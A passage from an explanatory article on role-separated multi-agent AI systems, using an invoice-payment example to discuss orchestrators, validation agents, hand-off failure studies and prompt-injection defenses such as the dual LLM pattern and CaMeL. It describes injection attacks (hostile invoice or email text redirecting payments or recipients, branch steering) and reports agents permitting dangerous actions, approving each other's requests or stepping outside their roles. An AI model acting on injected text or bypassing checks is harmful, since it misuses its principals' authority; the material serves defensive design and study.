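# Role-separated multi-agent AI systems: orchestrators, retrieval agents, validation agents and their limits

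## What role separation means and what it is meant to achieve

In a role-separated multi-agent AI system, several language-model agents share one task, each with a narrow job, its own permissions and an output that another component can check. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to other text. Organizations now connect these models to software that can search records, change files and send money, so a wrong output can do harm before anyone reads it. Dividing the work is one response to that risk. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers recommends multi-agent designs where compliance rules require a boundary. The guidance gives the example of financial firms in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

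### Agents, tools and the five roles

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent similarly, as a model that interacts repeatedly with an outside environment through tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The model only writes text. When that text is a tool call, the software runs the call and returns the result.

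In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat each tool call as the point at which a system should decide whether to allow the action. They include calls that read data as well as those that write it, since a harmless-looking query can expose private data. The number of tools is large and growing. A study they cite found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

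A multi-agent system runs two or more of these loops and passes material between them. Designers do not agree on names for the parts. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner, an executor and an optional verifier, while Surapani and colleagues put planners, retrievers and verifiers under an orchestrator. Most of the parts fall into five roles when sorted by the job they do. The last column of the table shows what each role would hold in a company that uses agents to pay its suppliers' invoices.

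| Role | Job | Access in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results | Can start the other components |
| Retrieval agent | Finds and reads material and passes on what is relevant | Can read invoices and supplier records |
| Recommendation agent | Proposes an action but cannot carry it out | No tools |
| Validation agent | Checks another agent's output before the system uses it | Can read purchase orders |
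| Executor | Holds the permission to change something in the world | Can make payments |

Suppose the company has ordered 40 office chairs at $110 each, and the supplier sends an invoice for $4,800. The retrieval agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier's record and passes the amount, the invoice number and the bank account on file to the recommendation agent, which proposes a payment of $4,800. The validation agent opens the purchase order, finds a total of $4,400 and rejects the proposal, so the executor never receives it. If the two totals had matched, the executor would have paid the invoice.

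Not every role needs a language model. The orchestrator can be ordinary code that starts the same steps in the same order each time. Del Rosario and colleagues note that the executor can be ordinary code too. There is a good case for this with payments, because nothing is left to interpret once the amount and the account are settled. Many designs also put a policy gate in front of the executor. The gate is code, separate from any model, that allows or refuses each proposed action under fixed rules, such as refusing every payment that lacks a purchase order number.

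### Instructions, contexts and permissions

Dividing a system into agents can separate its instructions, contexts or permissions. A system may have one of these separations without the others, so readers cannot tell from the term "multi-agent" which it has.

Separate instructions are the easiest kind of separation to set up. Each agent gets its own prompt, the text that sets out its job. Suppose the company tells its retrieval agent to "only read invoices, never pay them" but, for convenience, runs all its agents under one account that includes the payment tool. The prompt makes a payment less likely but can't prevent one. The model may produce a payment call by mistake, or because an invoice contains text that makes it follow someone else's instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The software will carry out the call in either case.

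In one recent test, prompt instructions often failed to stop models from permitting dangerous actions. Jing gave models from three different families a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 cases involving computer commands and files, five times each. Pooled across the models, 78.1% of the dangerous operations got through, as did 94.7% of the attempts to get round the rule. One model treated a bare request to go ahead as approval and permitted every dangerous operation. The other two also made the opposite error, demanding confirmation for legitimate deletions. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. The results support Jing's conclusion that "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism", but Jing built the cases to be hard, so the percentages do not predict how often an invoice reader would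 overstep its role in ordinary use.

A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including its prompt, the documents it has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. Agents with separate contexts work from different information. The validation agent in the invoice system might receive only the proposed payment and the purchase order, but not the invoice or the recommendation agent's reasons. A persuasive but false note on the invoice then cannot directly influence the check. It may still do so indirectly if the retrieval agent copies the note into its summary, because that summary becomes part of the next agent's context.

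Separate permissions limit which tools each component can use. The surrounding software sets these limits, and nothing the model does can widen them. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a plan that first calculates a total and then emails it. During the first step, the executor has the calculator but no access to email, so a hostile instruction that arrives then cannot make it send a message. They add that a planner may need no tools.

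The example uses a single executor whose tools change from step to step. A company can therefore restrict permissions or add agents without doing the other, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does.

### Where the ideas come from

Accountants divided duties long before software existed. In the manual *Auditing*, Dicksee (1909) advised professional auditors to start a new audit by listing everyone authorized to receive money, pay it or order goods, and to confirm later that someone had checked the invoices for quantity and price. The list lets an auditor see whether the same person both orders goods and pays for them.

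PEFA's *Dimension 25.1. Segregation of duties*, part of a handbook for assessing how governments manage public money, lists four responsibilities to keep separate: authorization, recording, custody of assets, and reconciliation or audit. For example, the person who authorizes a payment should not be the one who pays it. The aim is to ensure that no one can both commit an error or fraud and hide it. The five agent roles are incomplete by this standard. The invoice system separates approval from payment, but none of its agents keeps the books or compares them with the bank statement. Jing's design fills part of this gap with an independent auditor that reviews the record of actions on a schedule.

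The principle came to computer security from commerce. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had served the defense establishment's concern with secrecy and neglected the commercial need for correct records. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their proposed policy relied on separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which let users change data only through approved procedures.

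Least privilege is older within computing. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protecting stored information, including that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to audit only the programs that held it. Another of their principles, separation of privilege, requires two keys to open a lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident or deception is enough to open it. This principle is the closest ancestor of the rule that one agent proposes a payment and another approves it.

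Least privilege does not remove every risk, because some components need dangerous permissions to do their jobs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

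Every part had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the company, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare's first fix let programs switch between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user could then pass the compiler a token only for a file they were allowed to write.

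The executor in the invoice system is open to the same confusion. It needs access to the payment tool, and it pays whatever account number is in the message it receives. A fraudster who gets a false account number into that message can spend the company's money without permission. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content being acted on with the authority of the person who gave the agent its task.

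Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split OpenSSH, software for logging in to a computer over a network, into two processes. Before the split, OpenSSH handled each connection with full control of the machine. In the new design, an unprivileged process handles all the network traffic and must send a request to a second process, the monitor, when it needs something privileged. The monitor accepts a short list of requests that changes as the login proceeds, and it shuts down if it receives an invalid one. The unprivileged process can request a signature made with the machine's private key, but it never receives the key itself.

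After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges. Provos and colleagues made a rough estimate by assuming that programming errors are spread evenly through the code. If so, two thirds of future errors would no longer give an intruder extra power, and auditors could concentrate on the remaining third. Stronger evidence is that the split would have contained several serious flaws in earlier versions, including some that nobody knew about when the team did the work. The split added about 3,000 lines of code, roughly 7%, with no noticeable loss of speed. It also created a new target, because an intruder who took control of the unprivileged process could attack the monitor through the requests it accepts.

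Jacob and colleagues trace current agent designs back to this work. Most of those designs use a privileged agent to choose actions and a quarantined agent to handle content from untrusted sources. The analogy is closest when a policy gate receives the requests, because the gate, like the OpenSSH monitor, is ordinary code that accepts only a fixed list of requests. The analogy is looser when one language model sends free text to another, because no comparable list exists for free text.

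### Four claims and the case against them

Supporters of role separation expect it to limit the damage from a failure. If the retrieval agent has no access to a payment tool, the worst it can do directly is pass on false information. This claim depends on agents having separate permissions, and it has the longest track record of the claims made for role separation.

Role separation is also meant to produce better answers. An agent with one job has less to attend to, and a second agent may catch what the first missed. Del Rosario and colleagues argue that writing a full plan before acting improves a model's reasoning, and that a verifier adds a useful cross-check. Provos and colleagues set out to contain errors in OpenSSH, not to improve the program's results, so their work is no precedent for this goal.

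The remaining claims are that role separation makes a system easier to audit and test. Audits should be easier because handovers leave a record of what the retrieval agent found, what the recommendation agent proposed, and who or what approved it. Testing should be easier because a narrow job often has a known right answer. The company could plant errors in twenty of a hundred proposed payments and count how many its validation agent catches, which is simpler than grading the whole payment process. A good score would not show whether the agents work well together.

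All four claims are comparative, and the fair baseline is a single agent with the same tools and a stated budget. If a five-agent system beats a weaker system or one with a smaller budget, the result is little evidence that separating roles helped.

Critics object first that every added agent means more model calls, more waiting and more text to pass along. Checks also block some legitimate tasks. In Jing's tests the complete system refused 11.1% of them, though the refusals came from the policy gate and other enforcement code, not from the number of agents. Del Rosario and colleagues concede that an agent held to a fixed plan will follow it even if it is flawed, unless the design allows for replanning.

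Separation can also withhold information an agent needs. Jacob and colleagues describe a bug-fixing agent that, under strict separation, may not read bug reports because strangers wrote them. This protects the agent from hostile text, but it has to guess what is broken. The invoice system can fail in a way that is harder to notice. If the supplier bills for half the order and writes that 20 of the chairs will follow next month, but the retrieval agent passes on only the amount, the validation agent will reject a correct invoice.

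Separating roles also creates new ways for a system to fail. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents may bring hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials, and that authority may drift from what the user granted. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rules that the US Congress's audit office sets for federal agencies, similarly cautions that segregation of duties among people cannot absolutely prevent abuse, because employees may collude. An industry analysis that Jing cites describes a version of this problem in agents, which can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", although a person cannot. Even without such a route, two agents that run on the same model may misread a purchase order in the same way. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore advise giving an automated verifier a different prompt, persona or model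 from the planner's.

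## The orchestrator: dividing work and passing it on

The orchestrator decides which agent does what, in which order and with what information. The other agents receive only their own parts of the task, so they may have no way to detect that the orchestrator has divided the work badly or left a fact out of a message.

### One run from request to result

Suppose a clerk asks the invoice system to settle the chair supplier's invoice for $4,800. The orchestrator checks that the system should handle the request, then divides it into parts and works out their order. The system can read the invoice and look up the supplier at the same time. The validation agent has to wait until the recommendation agent has proposed a payment for it to check.

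Next, the orchestrator chooses an agent for each part. This choice is fixed in a small system, but in a large one a model may choose from a list of names and short descriptions. Mao, Qian and colleagues found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) that the labels describing agents can bias which of them an orchestrator trusts.

The orchestrator then sends each agent a message. For example, it might ask the validation agent to check a payment of $4,800 against the purchase order for the chairs. If the agents have separate contexts, that message is almost all the validation agent knows about the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a single agent, which can draw on everything it has read and done so far. When several agents share the work, they have to compress that history into messages, and some of it gets lost.

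The results may conflict. Here the recommendation agent proposes $4,800, while the purchase order comes to $4,400. The orchestrator could end the run there or have the retrieval agent look for an explanation. That agent might find an email agreeing to a new price of $120 a chair, which would make the invoice correct, but the email could be part of a fraud. An orchestrator with authority to overrule the validation agent might accept the email and send the payment on, whereas one without that authority would have to refer the question to the purchasing department.

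Designers need to settle such questions before the system runs. Kim and colleagues list four: how the orchestrator combines results, whether it can override other agents, whether memory carries over between rounds, and what ends the run. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) add which agents may message which, when they must wait for each other, and what happens when one fails. The stopping rule needs particular care because a payment may go out unchecked if a run ends too early, but with no limit two agents can pass the same invoice back and forth until the budget runs out.

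### Four ways to arrange the agents

Some multi-agent systems have no orchestrator. Kim and colleagues distinguish four arrangements by who can exchange messages with whom:

- In an **independent** arrangement, the agents work alone and a final step gathers their outputs. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, that step joined the outputs together without comparing them.
- In a **centralized** arrangement, each agent exchanges messages only with the orchestrator, which can run several rounds of work.
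- In a **decentralized** arrangement, all the agents can message one another, and they debate for a number of rounds to reach agreement.
- A **hybrid** arrangement has an orchestrator but also allows some direct messages between agents.

The arrangements differ in how fast the number of model calls grows. In the table, *n* is the number of agents, *k* is the most steps each can take in a round, *r* is the number of orchestrator rounds, *d* is the number of debate rounds, and *p* is the number of rounds in which agents in a hybrid exchange direct messages. The formulas describe growth, not exact counts. To give a sense of scale, the last column shows what they would give as counts for three agents, five steps each, two rounds of orchestration or debate, and one round of direct messages.

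| Arrangement | Growth in model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | *k* | 5 |
| Independent | *nk* + 1 | 16 |
| Decentralized | *dnk* + 1 | 31 |
| Centralized | *rnk* + *r* | 32 |
| Hybrid | *rnk* + *r* + *p* | 33 |

Kim and colleagues also give a higher formula for the hybrid, (*r* + *p*)*nk*, which would bring the example to 45. It fits a system in which every round of direct messages sets off a full round of work. In all the arrangements with repeated rounds, the number of calls grows with the number of agents times the number of rounds, so adding a second round increases it about as much as doubling the team. Kim and colleagues compared 260 configurations and found that whether the extra calls are worth it depends on the task.

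The invoice system is centralized, which suits role separation because the recommendation agent cannot contact the executor directly. In a decentralized system it could, unless the software restricted which agents could message each other.

### Fixed code or a model in charge

An orchestrator can be ordinary code that follows a set path, or a language model that chooses the path as it goes. Bellver-Soler, Ramos-Varela and colleagues (2026), in *ORCHESTRA*, describe a museum guide run by fixed code. Visitors ask about the exhibits in speech, text or images, and a program called the Manager takes every request through the same sequence:

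1. Log the request and give it a tracking number.
2. Turn any speech or image into text.
3. Check the text for toxic content and detect the visitor's mood.
4. Assemble a prompt.
5. Have a language model write the answer.
6. Check the answer for toxic content.
7. Turn the answer into speech, if the visitor wants it.
8. Record how each part performed and return the answer.

Only the model in the fifth step has any freedom. It can choose its tone and call tools, such as one that fetches a floor plan, but it cannot skip a safety check because it does not control the sequence of steps.

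The Manager also has fixed responses to failure. It retries a failed component up to twice, waiting longer the second time. If the mood detector is still down, the Manager treats the mood as neutral. If the search component is down, the answer includes a warning that some information may be missing. Each event goes into the log under the request's tracking number, so an engineer can see which component failed and when.

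Bellver-Soler and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Every request passes through a single Manager, which may become a bottleneck. The steps run one after another, so long recordings take a long time to process. A request that does not fit this sequence may need new code. The logs are also more useful for finding slow components than false answers, since the system does not yet evaluate reasoning or factual accuracy.

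Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production*, an October 2026 account of customers' systems, describes an orchestrator that is itself an agent. The example combines several companies' assistants for business users. The orchestrator checks whether a question is in scope and delegates it to specialist agents, which query company data, run code in an isolated environment and draw on confidential material that may inform an answer but must not appear in it. Microsoft's platform gives each agent its own identity and can record what the agents do. The customer is still responsible for deciding what the application may do, for its effects on the business, and for showing that the whole system works.

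Microsoft sells this platform, so its account is better evidence of what such a system contains than of how well it performs. Microsoft acknowledges that several of the controls, including those that intervene on tool calls and limit outgoing network traffic, were still in preview, and it does not recommend preview features for production use.

A model can handle requests that no programmer foresaw, such as an invoice that arrives with a credit note for an earlier order. But it may choose a different path each time, and text in the results it reads can mislead it. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied the first problem at IBM, where models had to find the faults behind alarms in a computer system. When a model ran the whole investigation, even the best one tested was inconsistent. It found the answer at least once in 89% of scenarios, but it found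 the answer in most of its runs in only 74% of scenarios.

In their alternative, ordinary code chose which component to examine next and kept the records, while the model judged one component at a time as a cause, a symptom, healthy or unclear. If a judgment changed, the code had the model reassess the neighboring components. Jha and colleagues scored the diagnoses that a majority of runs agreed on, using a measure that penalizes both missed and false causes. The new design scored seven times as high on average. Not all of the gain came from putting code in charge, because the design also added a systematic way to follow dependencies and revise earlier judgments. The design also suits a task whose structure engineers largely know in advance.

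When a system pays invoices, for example, code can make sure that every invoice goes through the same checks, and a model can help decide what to look for in exceptions, such as when two totals disagree.

### How hand-offs fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited study of these failures. Experts read 150 traces, the step-by-step records of runs, and listed the failure modes they saw. They refined the definitions until they applied them consistently, reaching a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then used the list to label a larger collection, for a total of 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, covering coding, mathematics and general-purpose tasks.

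The list has 14 failure modes in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures recorded, and one run can contain several.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | An agent ignores a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned job | 1.5% |
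| | Step repetition | An agent repeats work it has finished | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent forgets recent exchanges and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unawareness of stopping conditions | An agent does not recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear information | 6.8% |
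| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | An agent does not share what another needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what it concluded | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
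| | Missing or incomplete verification | Errors go through because no agent checked properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the work but gets the check wrong | 9.1% |

These failure modes can combine, as they did in one failed run where a supervisor agent tried to log in to an account with help from a phone agent. The phone agent had information about the required username format but did not pass it on, and the supervisor did not ask for it. The supervisor repeatedly tried the wrong username and then gave up.

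Hand-off failures like the one in that run are uncommon in Cemri and colleagues' data, where withheld information and ignored input together make up less than 3% of the total. Step repetition, the most common failure, can also happen to an agent working alone, as can a mismatch between reasoning and action. Cemri and colleagues labeled only multi-agent runs, so their figures don't measure how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided. The figures may also understate omissions, because a missing fact is harder to spot in a trace than a repeated step.

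The labels are uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that model judges given the same final response and correct answer can disagree about the cause. Cemri and colleagues' labeling model had more evidence because it read whole traces, but small differences between the shares still mean little. The results also come from benchmark tasks rather than everyday use, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite the study for failure rates of 41% to 87% "in production".

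Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that a message's meaning can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. In the invoice system, the retrieval agent might report that "an email says the new price was agreed". The orchestrator shortens this to "the new price was agreed", and the recommendation agent then writes of "the approved price". The validation agent cannot tell that the claim of approval comes from a single email. A message format with a required field for the source would have preserved that fact.

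In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens after a mistake. They ran 7,300 tasks in which groups of agents answered questions or wrote code, and studied the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong result. In most debates, each agent answered alone, then saw the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own, for up to five rounds.

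Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of these debates, but this is true almost by definition of a long debate that ends with a wrong answer. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups. But agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% and 8%, respectively. The labeling model was told which debates had failed but not which had succeeded, so only large gaps like these deserve much weight.

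In the same debates, when an agent was right and the majority was wrong, the group overrode that agent more often (13.5% of debates) than it gave in (5.8%). An orchestrator that settles conflicts by counting votes would have the same weakness. For example, the retrieval and recommendation agents might both support a payment of $4,800 only because they relied on the same invoice. They would outvote the validation agent two to one, even though it alone had read the purchase order.

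Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the debates at a time while keeping the questions the same. Letting agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly improve results. Adding a supervisor made the group less likely to switch back and forth between answers but did not reduce failures overall. Giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Those roles were mostly instructions to act as, for example, a skeptic or a verifier, so the result is evidence against relying on separate instructions but has no bearing on separate permissions. The debates used open-weight models, some of them small, and did not include long tasks with many tools.

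### Why the orchestrator concentrates risk

If the validation agent misreads a purchase order, one payment is wrong, but an orchestrator that misunderstands the request can send every agent to work on the wrong thing. Their results may still agree with one another. The orchestrator also reads what all the other agents produce, so it can pick up a false statement from any of them and spread it through the messages it writes.

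An orchestrator without access to the payment tool can still cause a payment by sending the executor a message that the checks are complete. This makes it a possible confused deputy, like the compiler Hardy described. Least privilege gives limited protection because the orchestrator's job is to start other components.

A policy gate can reduce the danger if it does not rely on the orchestrator's report that a payment was validated. It could instead require a record that comes directly from the validation agent and matches the payment's exact amount and bank account. A misled orchestrator could then delay or block a payment, but could not send one that had skipped validation. It could still give the validation agent misleading information.

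Concentrating control also gives engineers one place to record messages, set limits and stop a run, because all the messages go through one component. A decentralized system avoids the single point of failure, but its designers have to control many more routes between agents.

### What stronger models can fix

Cemri and colleagues' main results come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now well behind the best. Stronger models should repeat fewer steps, follow instructions more closely and check work more accurately. The 2025 proportions are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the list of failure modes will probably stay useful for longer.

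Some of the failures clearly came from the design, because changing it helped even with the same model. Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the staff of a software company. Clearer role instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Checking the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6 points, though most of the programs still failed. They conjecture that better models alone will not remove every failure, since organizations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured. The ChatDev results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a stronger model might have solved the same tasks without the changes.

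In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked for one kind of failure that better reasoning might prevent, in which an agent misjudges what another knows or needs. They coded 242 of the traces that Cemri and colleagues had labeled as misalignment between agents, and found 39 clear cases. In one, a coding agent wrote a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only whole hours, and the testing agent tested the schedule without checking the format. The count may understate how many of the 242 failures better models could fix, because Ishfaq and Melo wanted good test questions and set aside ambiguous cases. It also comes mostly from one framework, which produced 217 of the traces.

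Separate contexts change which failures are possible. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the 14 failure modes depend on agents sharing a process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. These account for about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded. But with separate contexts, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, and the scope of a task may change when one agent delegates it to another.

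It is hard to measure how much of this comes from the division of work itself. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov note that most comparisons change both how the agents are arranged and what information they have. They tested five arrangements on 100 forecasting questions, using the same model, tools and prompt template. No difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

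A more capable model cannot make up for information it never receives. If the validation agent doesn't receive the supplier's note about a partial delivery, a strong model may guess why the amount is low and ask, if the design allows questions, while a weaker one may reject the invoice. Passing on the note would solve the problem but also expose the agent to text written by an outsider.

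## The retrieval agent: reading untrusted material without power to act

The retrieval agent in the invoice system cannot make payments, but the other agents act on what it passes on. Some of the text it reads comes from outsiders and may be an attempt to control the system. Designers can limit what the retrieval agent passes on, but not too tightly, because the other agents need some of the outsiders' text to do their jobs.

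### How prompt injection works

Suppose an invoice contains a line instructing any AI system that reads it to pay a different bank account. A language model receives the invoice and the company's instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow that line as if the company had written it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) attributes the problem to this mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison writes that no known method reliably makes a model obey instructions in one part of its input while treating the rest only as material to process.

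The attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will read it, not access to the company's systems. If the model can make payments, it becomes a confused deputy, meaning that the attacker can use the model's authority to make payments they couldn't make themselves.

Newer models resist most known attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacks against agents built on GPT-5.5, and all failed, even without an added defense. They caution that their attacks may have been too weak, and cite a large public competition in which every frontier model tested was vulnerable to some attacks. Filters that look for hostile text can also let some attacks through. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep searching for the 1% that get through.

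*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) therefore assumes that some injections will fool the model. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, such as a payment.

A company can follow the principle without adding an agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes a single agent that permanently loses its consequential tools the first time it reads outside text. Dongol proves that, under stated assumptions, including that each injection triggers only one tool call, injections cannot extract secrets that the agent's normal work would never reveal. Withdrawing the tools after the reading would leave a gap in which an attack can succeed. However, such an agent cannot read an email and then reply to it. A second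 agent could send the reply, but it would need to know what the email said.

### A test of separate reading and acting

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much it helps to assign reading and acting to different agents. Their March 2026 experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send messages its user had not asked for.

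Cheng and Tsao removed failures and duplicates from the participants' 461,640 attempts, leaving 22,899 attacks that had worked on older models. They ran these against a single OpenClaw agent that used gpt-5-mini and could both read and send email. Only 649 (2.83%) succeeded, and they used those to compare four set-ups.

| Set-up | Successful attacks | Share of 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
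| Single agent with structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with separate tools | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with separate tools and structured output | 0 | 0% |

In the two-agent set-ups, the reading agent could only store a summary. The acting agent could retrieve the summary and send email, but it never saw the original messages. Structured output required the summary to follow a fixed format, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items.

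Structured output alone did worst against attacks seeking confidential budget figures, 28.3% of which succeeded. A manipulated model can still write an instruction into the summary field, and in this set-up the same agent could send email. Both two-agent set-ups stopped all 173 attacks of this kind.

Cheng and Tsao credit the division of tools, since the reading agent cannot send an email whatever it reads. But the two agents also had separate contexts, and the experiment does not show how much each separation contributed. The separate contexts probably mattered, because the acting agent could still send email and received a good deal of injected content. In the full system, a pattern-matching check flagged such content in 63.7% of the summaries but did not block it. The check looked for signs such as email addresses, so it may have counted some harmless text and missed instructions worded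 differently. Cheng and Tsao think the attacks failed anyway because a summary removes the persuasive language around an instruction.

The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use than the table suggests. The single agent's rate is 100% because the test used only attacks that had already succeeded against it, and it had resisted 97.2% of the full set. Models also vary from run to run, so the same agent might have resisted some of the 649 attacks on a second attempt. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that structured output helps once the agents are separate. Zero successes in 649 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%.

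More seriously, Cheng and Tsao did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. The participants in Microsoft's challenge were attacking a single assistant, so their text did not need to work after being summarized.

Cheng and Tsao also did not measure success on legitimate tasks, so a system that never sent any email would score 0% too. *The Same Zero* (2026) found a similar problem on banking tasks, where one defense that limits an agent's tools stopped every attack but cut task completion from 86.6% to 25.0%.

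The experiment is good evidence that separating the agents stops ready-made attacks. It doesn't show what a determined attacker could do through the summary, which is free text that an outsider can influence. Several other designs are meant to prevent or limit such attacks.

### Passing references instead of text

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed that the model with the tools should never see outside text at all. In this design, a privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes material between them and stores each result under a label. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

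1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to summarize VAR1.
3. The controller gives the quarantined model the text of the email and stores its summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model directs the whole task but sees only the labels. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

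An injection can still change what VAR2 contains, and a false summary might persuade the user to do something harmful, such as pasting private data into an attacker's website. Users can also paste hostile text into their own requests, which the privileged model trusts. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model.

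Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another weakness, which Willison describes. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract that address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without having read any hostile text.

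### Fixing the plan before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, a model decides on its tool calls before it reads any outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a known address. Text from the calendar can flow into the email, but it cannot add a step or change the recipient. A hostile calendar entry could still rewrite the body of the email.

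CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines a fixed plan with the dual LLM design. The privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts the details the program needs, such as an address. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules. As Willison explains, a rule could let the system email a known address but require the user's approval for any other, which deals with the problem of Bob's address.

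Someone has to write and update those rules, and users who receive too many approval requests may start approving everything. An attacker may also be able to influence which branch of the plan runs. If the program pays an invoice when two totals match and holds it when they differ, a false total can determine whether the invoice is paid. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker cannot add a new action, but an action already in the plan may be harmful enough.

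Other weaknesses lie in the software around the models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of a secret that affects a value only indirectly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the design treats the user's first request as trusted and does not prevent manipulated output or leaks through side channels. The plan itself can also be too permissive. With the rules switched off, Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two attacked runs, the privileged model wrote a program that could turn the file's text into calls to any of the tools, which defeated the purpose of fixing the plan in advance.

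### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

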